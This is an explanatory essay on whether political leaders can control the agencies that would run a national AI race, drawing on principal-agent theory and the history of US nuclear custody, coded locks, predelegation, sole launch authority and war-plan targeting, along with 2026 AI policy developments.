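# Political control of national security establishments in an AI race, and what nuclear-weapons bureaucracies teach about it

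## What political control means, and why a race makes it harder

Political control of a national security establishment is the ability of a country's leaders to know what its armed forces, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and contractors are doing, to decide what they should do, and to get them to do it. The leaders, whom some writers call elites, may be elected politicians, as in the United States, or a ruling few, as in China. Scholars once focused mainly on armies and coups, but nuclear weapons widened the subject. After 1945, large, secretive organisations built, guarded and planned to use weapons that could destroy whole countries, and a few politicians, most without technical training, had to direct the work.

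Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and officials in Washington describe the contest in nuclear terms. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Wright's department owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. If the government takes charge of advanced AI, the work will probably go to that department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, largely the same bodies that ran the nuclear programme. Their record under earlier presidents is the closest available evidence of how they would behave.

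Political control matters because, if leaders cannot see into a programme, the people running it might skip safety tests, exaggerate a rival's progress or use a system in ways nobody approved. Race risk is the added chance of war, accident or loss of control over AI that comes from hurrying to stay ahead. It depends partly on whether anyone at the top can order a slowdown and have it carried out.

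### Three ways control fails

The most obvious failure is disobedience, when an agency acts against a clear order. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) studies two American cases. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and General Colin Powell, then the country's senior officer, blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces.

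Leaders' loss of control is harder to spot when an agency is obeying a vague order. Leaders tell an air force to deter an attack, or an AI programme to stay ahead of China, and the agency works out what that requires. Nobody has disobeyed, but the agency's staff now make the important choices, such as which targets to hit and how much to test a system before using it, although no voter or ruling party picked them to do so. In *Armed servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2003) counts this as a failure of control. His tests, which the essay *Agency Theory* sets out in detail, include whether civilians' decisions are substantive or merely nominal, and whether civilians themselves choose which decisions to delegate.

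The remaining failure is waste. The agency does what its leaders asked, but spends several times what is necessary or builds far more than the task needs. *Agency Theory* compares the leader to a car owner who has to ask the mechanic what is wrong with the car. The mechanic understands the car better than the owner does, and earns more if the repair is more expensive. An armed service that advises on threats and then receives money to meet them has a similar reason to exaggerate.

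These problems have different remedies. A president can dismiss a general who disobeys. Dismissal doesn't help when an order is too vague to disobey; the president then has to write a better order and may not know enough to do so. Controlling waste requires someone outside the agency who knows what the work should cost.

### When an agency complies

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) was for decades the standard account of why officers obey civilians. Huntington argued that a professional officer corps submits voluntarily to civilian authority if civilians leave it alone in its own field. But this arrangement keeps officers out of politics by giving them autonomy, so civilians lose control over military affairs. Huntington's forecast also failed. He thought the United States could survive the Cold War only by replacing its liberal values with conservative ones, but Feaver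 points out that the same decades brought the civil rights movement and a wide expansion of individual rights.

Feaver instead borrows the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has better information and partly different aims. Civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. The military is "working" when it pursues what civilians want and "shirking" when it pursues anything else, even if it puts great effort into it. Officers may shirk because they want policies that do not waste their lives, overwhelming force when they do fight, or freedom from interference. Whether they shirk depends on whether they expect civilians to find out and then punish them. Economists had mostly assumed that punishment would follow, but Feaver did not, because armies are hard to punish.

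A much simplified version of the condition fits on one line. An agency complies when

gain < p × q × C

where the gain is what the agency gets from going its own way, p is the chance that leaders notice, q is the chance that they punish what they have noticed, and C is the cost of the punishment to the agency. (Feaver's own model is a game in which leaders first choose how closely to watch.) Suppose the gain is 10 and the punishment would cost the agency 100. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, which is less than 10, and the agency does not comply. If leaders double their chance of noticing, to 0.6, the expected penalty rises to 12 and the agency falls into line.

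Because the terms multiply, weakness in one can cancel strength in another. If monitoring stays at the better level but leaders are half as willing to punish, so that q is 0.1, the expected penalty falls back to 6. If leaders appoint people who want roughly what they want, and the gain from shirking drops from 10 to 5, even the original weak oversight is enough to deter it. Feaver treats military honour in the same way, as something officers value that can make shirking less attractive.

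Leaders can raise p in several ways. They can run audits and hearings, which Feaver calls "police patrols". They can also rely on "fire alarms", outsiders with a reason to watch the agency and complain, such as journalists, think tanks or a rival service. They can vet senior appointments, delegate less, or take back powers they have delegated. Punishments range from a private rebuke to budget cuts, forced retirement and trial in a military court.

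The condition fits disobedience best. When an order is vague, p hardly means anything, because there is no standard against which anyone could notice a breach. Feaver also confined his theory to countries whose officers accept that civilians may punish them, a restriction that *Agency Theory* disputes using African cases. He wrote about armed forces, and leaders have one advantage with AI companies that they lack with an army, which is that they can move a contract from one company to another.

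### What a race changes

A race lowers p first of all through secrecy. Programmes that a rival would like to copy admit few outsiders, and fire alarms fail when the people who might raise them lack clearance. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the Manhattan Project on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Speed also lowers p, because inspection takes time. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* gives Feaver's rule that the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it tends to be. In a race, that cost includes the lead lost to each review, and an overseer who reports after six months may be describing a system that the agency has already replaced.

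The chance of punishment, q, falls in a race because leaders need the agency. A budget cut is a fitting punishment for an agency that has inflated a threat to win money, but in a race it slows the programme that leaders want to speed up. The two cases in Bessner and Lorber show how much q can vary even when the chance of detection, p, is close to 1, since both generals acted in plain view. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, while Clinton left Powell in his post and settled for a compromise. MacArthur's dismissal counts against the claim that emergencies protect the disobedient, because Truman acted in the middle of a war. But Truman had a capable successor, Matthew Ridgway, already commanding in Korea. It is much less clear how many people could take over a leading AI programme at a week's notice.

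Michael Desch took nearly the opposite view in a 1999 book that *Agency Theory* summarises, arguing that civilian control is weakest when the outside threat is lowest. Clinton's trouble with Powell, a year after the Soviet Union dissolved, fits this view well. Desch's view is compatible with the condition above, because a common enemy brings the aims of leaders and officers closer together and so reduces the gain from disobeying. A race therefore both helps and hurts civilian control. It probably makes open defiance rarer, but it does much less to stop an agency from filling in vague orders as it likes or overspending on a programme that everyone wants, and the loss of p and q matters in those cases.

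Better monitoring of the agency would not by itself restore political control. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect commanders who feel they are losing autonomy to bargain instead over how many resources the president commits to a crisis.

Leaders who see all this may still feel unable to slow down, because of what political scientists since John Herz in 1950 have called the security dilemma. One state arms to be safe. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are defensive, so it arms too, which leaves the first state less safe than before. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. The dilemma also gives influence to whoever estimates the rival's strength, usually the national security establishment itself.

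President Eisenhower, a former general, thought that the influence went further. In his farewell address of 17 January 1961, he warned of the "unwarranted influence" of a "military-industrial complex", by which he meant the armed forces and the arms industry. Later writers add the legislators whose districts depend on the contracts. He also warned that public policy could become captive to a scientific and technological elite. Eisenhower feared that the agents would shape their leaders' wishes, so his worry does not fit neatly into p × q × C, which takes those wishes as given. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, makes a similar charge about the nuclear arms race, in which he says private contractors did their best to keep Washington on permanent alert so that they would keep receiving money.

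### Would leaders handle AI well?

The argument about AI began with leaders' judgement rather than their control of national security establishments. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, asked whether the world's elites would manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by others. He sketched a hopeful argument, whose outline he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, that powerful people will take precautions if AI gives visible signs of its approach and they understand the danger. This did not much reassure Muehlhauser, who thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that AI had a better than one in ten chance of arriving without visible signs, and that the precautions would probably fall short. The worry about visible signs now looks the weakest of the three, since by 2026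 presidents and company heads were arguing about the danger in public.

Optimists among the respondents observed that states had used only two nuclear weapons in war, although the world held more than 10,000. Sceptics replied that junior people deserved some of the credit. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning centre, judged a signal of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. Petrov arguably disobeyed nobody, since judging the signal was his job, but the case suggests that discretion low in the chain of command can avert a disaster that strict procedure would not. Feaver rejects that as a principle, writing that the republic is "better served even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking".

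The essayist Gwern makes the pessimists' case through a story, *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*. It recounts the start of the nuclear arms race as if it were happening seventy years in the future, and later reveals that it is set seventy years ago. A country called Nacirema (America) develops a technology of enormous promise and uses a prototype abroad, killing hundreds of thousands of people. A hostile eastern power is sure to copy it, though experts expect that to take a decade or more. A leading scientist (John von Neumann) proposes threatening the rival with destruction unless it submits to inspection. The politicians do nothing of consequence, the rival needs half the expected time, and an arms race begins. Gwern reasons that if leaders failed with clear evidence, expert advice and years to act, nobody should count on them to handle AI.

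The first critics answered that the leaders had been right. An ultimatum would have meant inspectors in every research institute, in allied and hostile countries alike, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous. Stalin might have called the bluff while America had few bombs. The critics also pointed out that the world had survived. Gwern replied that inspectors would only have had to watch the bottlenecks, such as uranium ore and the huge amounts of electricity that enrichment consumed. He thought survival was poor evidence for the leaders' policy, just as a winning ticket is a poor argument for playing the lottery, because nobody would be left to debate the policy if it had failed.

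Gwern is right that survival is weak evidence that the policy was safe. But his test of competence is a bad one, because he faults leaders for declining a plan that could itself have started a war. They also did more than the story suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms. Neither side of the exchange separates what leaders decided from what their agencies then did, and judging the nuclear record requires considering both.

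### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the discussion towards how a government AI project would be organised. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) by 2027 or 2028. He did not expect outright nationalisation but did not rule it out. The Pentagon might deal with AI laboratories as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In his scenario, the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

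His main argument is that systems far more capable than people would be the most powerful weapons in existence, and no company head should command them alone. He wrote that laboratories' own governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, whereas courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. Competing companies would also find it hard to give up part of their lead for safety, while a single project could choose to.

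The case for merging the laboratories into a government project is weak where it assumes that the government's chain of command works as designed. Aschenbrenner concedes that the project might be incompetent and that hardly anyone has worked out its checks and balances; he suggests Senate confirmation for its chief officials. Gibbons notes that even in the American nuclear chain of command, the president alone can order a launch. A merger would also eliminate rival laboratories, which can warn of problems and which let the government threaten to move its contract elsewhere.

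Several of his other forecasts have done well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* profile of November 2026 that credits him with foreseeing AI spending on the scale of the American defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and systems that outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. The government project is less advanced. In late September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). By mid-October the force was telling laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, covers the use of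 AI by military and intelligence agencies.

Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December. According to the White House, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a compliance review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027. In Feaver's terms, this may raise p a little, although the companies will be hiring their own auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, it adds almost nothing to q.

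Whether the government will own part or all of the leading AI companies is undecided. Trump told *TIME* that he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He had in mind the government's stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for full state ownership on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer argues against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing such demands as a reflexive response to every technological revolution. In early December 2026 the companies still owned and ran the leading American systems, and nothing announced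 amounted to the merged, publicly financed project that Aschenbrenner described, though his deadline was still up to two years away.

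## Custody, codes and advance permission: who could use nuclear weapons

A nuclear arsenal has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack has wrecked the capital, and they must never go off by accident or on anyone else's order. Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Most precautions that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. For example, storing bombs in a distant vault keeps a rogue pilot from using them, but it also stops a loyal pilot if the order to open the vault never arrives.

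Feaver described two ways of handling the dilemma. Under assertive control, which favours "never", civilians prevent officers from using the weapons on their own by holding either the weapons or a code needed to use them. Under delegative control, which favours "always", officers hold weapons they could fire at once, and leaders rely on discipline and advance instructions. States have moved back and forth between the two, according to an article on War on the Rocks, a defence website. The United States began with nearly complete assertive control, gave up much of it in the 1950s, and later used locks to recover part of it.

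### Who held the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and let the president direct it to deliver them to the armed forces. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history that the Pentagon later declassified, traces the long dispute that followed. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the military custody of the stockpile. Forrestal argued that crews needed to train with the weapon and know its defects, and that divided responsibility would cause confusion if an enemy struck first. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not an ordinary weapon and that custody involved the president's constitutional powers.

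Truman sided with Lilienthal. He had already told Forrestal that he would keep the decision to use the bomb himself and not leave it to "some dashing lieutenant colonel". He also had the coming election in mind, according to Forrestal's diary, and offered to reconsider the question afterwards. The services had also damaged their own case. That May, Truman's budget director, James Webb, had watched Truman hand a written reprimand to each of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services. Webb thought it a terrible prospect to give atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services.

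Civilian custody then gave way in stages. Crews stored the nuclear cores of early bombs separately and inserted them before use, so a president could give the military most of a bomb without giving it a working one. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military keep the non-nuclear parts at overseas bases, and by the end of July there were 89 sets in Britain. In April 1951, the month he dismissed MacArthur, he released nine complete bombs and assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. By then soldiers were doing so much of the inspection and maintenance that the commission's chairman called its custody an empty concept.

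President Eisenhower approved the deployment of cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers in June 1953. The Pentagon wanted the rest of the stockpile too, partly because it distrusted the plan for an emergency handover. The commission estimated that an order would reach the storage sites twelve minutes after the president acted. Deputy Defence Secretary Roger Kyes answered that this assumed ideal conditions, and that in practice officials would have to notify many people in scattered places. The balance changed quickly, according to figures from Wainstein and colleagues.

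| Year | Weapons held by the commission | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The rest followed in the 1960s. No officer had to defy a president for any of these transfers to happen. Each one solved a real problem of distance or time, and each seemed more urgent than the last because the Soviet arsenal was growing.

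Custody was still separate from authority to use the weapons. Truman kept the decision to use them for himself and refused to say in advance what he would do, so the services had to plan for war without knowing whether they could use their main weapon. Eisenhower removed some of the doubt in October 1953, when he approved a policy paper that let the Joint Chiefs plan on using nuclear weapons wherever that made military sense. He kept the power to release the weapons, but Wainstein and colleagues read the paper as, in effect, a promise to release them when the military asked.

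### Permission in advance

Eisenhower went further on 22 May 1957, when he authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from him. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* takes its title from the instructions that carried this out. Eisenhower told Thomas Gates, his last defence secretary, that he had written parts of the instructions himself, and asked him to brief the commanders so that they all understood both the letter and the spirit. As many as seven senior commanders were given such advance authority, also called predelegation, between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's.

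Commanders given advance permission to use nuclear weapons might use it in ways the president did not intend. General Curtis LeMay, who built up the bomber force at Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. A permission meant for moments when nobody could reach the president did not obviously cover a decision to start a nuclear war. Later instructions were also broad. Under a plan called Furtherance, if the president was dead or missing, commanders could in some circumstances launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response could target one country alone, and so that a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear response.

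The case for advance authority begins with the weakness of the alternatives. The law of succession runs from the vice-president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and a single strike on Washington could kill most of them. Few of the survivors would know the war plans. Command could instead pass automatically down the military hierarchy, but then the country might find itself with two commanders-in-chief when a missing politician came back on the line. Feaver and Geers point out that advance instructions keep the legal authority with the president, who can make them as narrow as he likes, and cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear attack. (The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to deal with the same fear.)

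The main objection is that the arrangement works only if the commander already has everything needed to issue a valid order, which means he can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. A coded lock would not restrain him, because he must hold the code himself for the advance permission to serve its purpose. Leaders who grant advance authority are therefore relying on his integrity.

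Bruce Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, says that senior commanders also passed the permission down to officers of roughly two-star rank. He draws on his own service as a missile launch officer and on conversations with retired generals. One such officer, later deputy head of Strategic Air Command, told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out attack. Accounts differ on how long the permissions lasted. Feaver and Geers report a plan to revoke some or all of them in 1976, and say that nobody outside government knows whether any survive. Blair says they continued under Ronald Reagan and ended in about 1993, under Bill Clinton. His evidence is mostly private conversation, but he says that William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, confirmed that the permissions had been rolled back.

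In 1959 and 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied how nuclear orders would travel across the Pacific. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalls hearing that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in Hawaii, had a letter from Eisenhower letting him use nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Washington. Felt had given similar permission to subordinates because radio links between Hawaii and the western Pacific often failed for part of the day.

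At Kunsan, an airfield in South Korea, Ellsberg asked the major commanding a small force of nuclear-armed fighters what he would do if communications failed and he believed that war had begun. The major had no authority to launch on his own, but said he would send the planes up anyway, because a commander had a right to protect his force. The pilots were supposed to circle and return unless they received a further order to attack. The major thought they would probably come back, but he was less confident about what the others would do if one pilot broke away and headed for his target.

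The Kunsan story rests on Ellsberg's word, and he published it more than half a century after the conversation. The declassified instructions do confirm that presidents gave permission and that it reached the theatre commanders. If the major meant what he said, far more people could in practice have started a nuclear war than had any permission to do so, and nobody in Washington could have learned this by reading the orders.

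### The coded lock

Weapons in Europe raised another problem because some were loaded on other countries' aircraft. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On one German runway they found a fully armed aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off. The only American control over its bombs was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

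After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies, and engineers at the Sandia laboratory began urgent work on a coded lock. They first called it a "prescribed action link". Officials changed the name to "permissive action link", or PAL, hoping the armed forces would find it less objectionable.

Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands on 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought that existing equipment would go a long way towards stopping a deranged person and would deter unauthorised use by troops.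 Making a stolen weapon useless would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with, which engineers had yet to develop.

In the simplest version, a switch inside the weapon kept it from arming until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that engineers could not easily refit got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For some short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Later designs limited the number of wrong guesses and sat deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass the lock would disable the warhead. Kennedy chose Wiesner's most complete option, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave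 the project top priority.

The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Officers feared that a lock might jam, or that the code might not arrive, when they needed the weapon. They also disliked losing independence. Their opposition softened when they saw that locks would let the military place weapons near the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them in the first days of a war.

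The Navy resisted the locks most successfully. It argued that submarines were hard to reach by radio, that no foreigners had custody of their missiles and that an enemy was unlikely to capture one. For decades, its submarines relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry, was too small for the first locks. In August 1963, officials postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until they had a feasibility study, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

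Installation fell well behind Kennedy's order. In 1974 a clash between two NATO members, evidently Greece and Turkey, led the defence secretary to ask about the weapons stationed in those countries, and he learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. Installing the rest took two more years. As late as 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

### Eight zeros

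Blair alleged in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had complied with an order to put coded locks on Minuteman missiles and then set every code to 00000000. He said his launch checklist in the early 1970s required crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero, and that the codes stayed at zeros until 1977. The Air Force rejected this in a 2014 statement to Congress, saying it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

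In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who had studied PALs, corrected Blair on one point. A PAL is part of the warhead, whereas the Minuteman device controlled the missile's launch, so a thief who detached the warhead would not have needed the launch code. But Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared that a lock would stop a legitimate launch. He also maintained that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Those officers were not the main political motive for PALs, but Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy expressly included "our own" forces among those whose unauthorised use of the weapons a lock should prevent.

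Blair is recalling a job he did himself, and the organisation that denies his account is embarrassed by it. His account is the more detailed, and it fits what the Air Force wanted. The original design also came close to allowing what he describes, a lock whose code everybody knew. Wiesner had assured Kennedy that any level of command could hold the combination, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready to fire as it had been before.

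PALs nonetheless gave leaders a kind of control that orders had not. Under the condition set out earlier, an agency complies because it expects leaders to notice and punish disobedience. A pilot without the code cannot arm the bomb even if nobody would notice or punish the attempt. Leaders learned that they needed this control from a congressional delegation that had walked out to the runway and questioned a sentry, rather than from official reports. Twelve years after Kennedy's order, a quarrel between allies revealed how incomplete the programme was. Anyone designing a power to disable AI models would similarly need outsiders to test whether it works and find out who can override it.

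### One person's decision

Locks and codes guard against anyone using American nuclear weapons without the president's order, but they do not restrain the president, who alone can give that order. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this sole authority as the American solution to the problem of civilian control, though a precarious one, because presidents may defer to military expertise.

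Blair describes the American procedure for responding to a Russian missile attack. The missiles take about thirty minutes to arrive, and after satellites detect them and officers assess the warning, the president has roughly six minutes to choose a response. He identifies himself to the Pentagon's war room with a code. Officers there send the missile, submarine and bomber crews a message about half the length of a tweet, containing the codes that unlock the weapons. The defence secretary may advise if he joins the call in time but has no vote. The military, not the president, has always held the launch codes. The codes can therefore stop a single crew from launching on its own, but the main restraint on the command staff is discipline.

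Walter Slocombe, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that executive control is democratic because voters choose the president, directly or nearly so, and every democracy leaves some military decisions almost wholly to its executive. Democracies also have clear legal rules on who takes over if a leader dies, which matters greatly during an attack. Requiring a second person to approve the order could slow a response, since an enemy can kill that person or cut them off. And if a cabinet member or a general could veto the order, an unelected official would have power over an elected one.

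Critics reply that control by one person is not control by law, because a president could begin a nuclear war without asking Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. *The arsenal and the ballot box* goes furthest, arguing that nuclear war is too fast and too destructive for any adequate democratic control, although the policy around it could become much more democratic. Blair has the more practical worry that a president might be drunk, ill or reckless, and the system would carry out his order as fast as any other.

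Blair describes a night in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, when he was on duty in a launch bunker in Montana. Henry Kissinger, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger and two other senior officials put American nuclear forces on worldwide alert while Richard Nixon slept, having gone to bed "under the influence". Schlesinger had also told the Pentagon to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from Nixon. Control that night depended on a few unelected officials. A defender of sole authority can call this usurpation, and a critic can answer that the officials improvised a check because the law had not supplied one.

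The argument from speed is strong for retaliation but weak for first use, when no missiles are on their way and the president can usually take hours or days to decide. Blair would require a small group of congressional leaders, the defence secretary and the attorney general to consent before any first use. He accepts that a second signature would help little once an attack seemed to be under way, because nobody would have time to think. He would rather abolish the option of launching on warning. Matthew Waxman, a law professor whom Blair consulted, thinks there are strong arguments that Congress can restrict first use, but expects the Justice Department to disagree. American courts do not settle such disputes, so the force of any restriction would depend on what Congress and the president of the day could agree on.

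## Nuclear war plans: how planners turned political guidance into thousands of targets

Codes and locks determined who could start a nuclear war, but officers had already written the plans for fighting it, and a president with six minutes to decide could not rewrite them. This division of labour dates from 1948. That May, the Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a formal study of atomic warfare because nobody had settled who could order it. He thought the Joint Chiefs might order it on their own initiative, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*.

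The reply, known as NSC-30, came in September, during the Berlin blockade. The National Security Council's draft, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president and required the armed forces to be ready to use them and to "plan accordingly". The council regarded choosing targets as mainly a military job. It also wanted the conduct of a war to advance the country's lasting political aims, but it gave nobody the task of checking the targets against those aims.

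The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), argues that NSC-30 left the military completely free to plan nuclear war. He finds no detailed national policy on how to use the weapons until 1974. Without one, the Joint Chiefs chose the types of target themselves. They began with Soviet cities and industry, and in 1949 added targets whose loss would slow an invasion of western Europe. In August 1950 they gave top priority to the Soviet means of delivering atomic bombs, which by 1955 meant about 960 airfields. In 1948 planners had envisaged dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities and killing 2.7 million people. By 1955 they expected a nuclear offensive to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union and allied countries.

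### The Air Force, the Navy and the submarines

By the late 1950s several commands had nuclear weapons and their own lists of targets. Officers held conferences to keep two commands from striking the same place at the same time, but these achieved little. Then the Navy developed Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could launch. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, believed that because the enemy could not find these missiles, the United States did not need to launch a huge, immediate strike. He thought a modest force that was aimed mainly at cities and could be fired later would deter an attack. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet nuclear forces as well as cities, which required far more weapons.

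The Air Force and the Navy both had money at stake. Admiral Gerry Miller, a Navy planner at the time, recalls in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that a service without a nuclear role could expect little from the defence budget. The Navy also suspected the Air Force of wanting command of its submarines. Glenn Kent, an Air Force colonel who had worked on the plan, describes in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) an Air Force memorandum recommending exactly that, although Miller's interviewer said Kent was adamant that he had never heard anyone ask for it. Kent persuaded his superiors to drop the demand and ask instead for a joint planning staff in Omaha, next to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC). SAC's commander would run it, with an admiral as his deputy.

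Burke took the dispute to President Eisenhower on 11 August 1960. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reconstructs their two-hour meeting from declassified records. Burke argued that the Joint Chiefs would struggle to review target lists drawn up by someone else. Eisenhower sympathised with some of this, but he wanted the first strikes to be simultaneous and approved the staff in Omaha. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, became its director. The next day Burke complained that Air Force leaders were using "exactly the same techniques as the Communists".

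Burke still made sure that the Navy was well represented on the staff in Omaha. SAC had expected five or six naval officers, and he sent about forty. Miller got a call on a Thursday morning telling him to move there by Sunday afternoon. SAC's powerful computers had been one argument for putting the staff in Omaha, but Navy officers checked that October and found that SAC used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.

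Eisenhower had already tried to limit the destruction itself. In November 1958 he heard a briefing on a war in which American forces would hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and he objected that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure. He later ordered a study of which targets would best deter an attack. The committee did not disobey him, but it answered a different question. It worked out which targets would let the United States prevail in a war, and it recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban ones. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, noted that prevailing would mean killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. In February 1960 Eisenhower worried aloud about overkill, meaning destruction beyond any useful purpose, but then approved the recommendation.

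### From a percentage to an arsenal

The Omaha staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Its first version, SIOP-62, took effect in 1961. Planners started from an intelligence file of about 4,000 installations and grouped neighbouring ones into "target islands" that a single aim point could cover. This gave them 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, according to the official history summarised in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007). They assigned weapons to each aim point and wrote a timing sheet for every bomber and missile, so that one weapon's explosion would not destroy the next on its way in.

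The number of weapons at each aim point depended on damage expectancy, the probability that the attack would do the required damage. In Miller's explanation, a weapon has to survive any attack on its base, leave the launcher, get past the defences, and explode close enough to the target. If, for illustration, the chances at these four steps are 90, 95, 85 and 83 per cent, they multiply to only about 60 per cent. If the guidance requires 90 per cent, planners have to send more than one weapon.

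If each weapon has a probability p of destroying the target, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, then n weapons destroy it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.6, two weapons aimed at the same target have an 84 per cent chance of destroying it, three have a 93.6 per cent chance and four have a 97.4 per cent chance. Requiring an 80 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 targets takes 2,000 weapons, and requiring 97 per cent takes 4,000. The first 1,000 weapons would destroy 600 targets on average, and the second 1,000 would raise that to 840. The last 2,000 would raise it to 974.

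Turned round, the formula gives the number of weapons needed to reach a required damage expectancy D:

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

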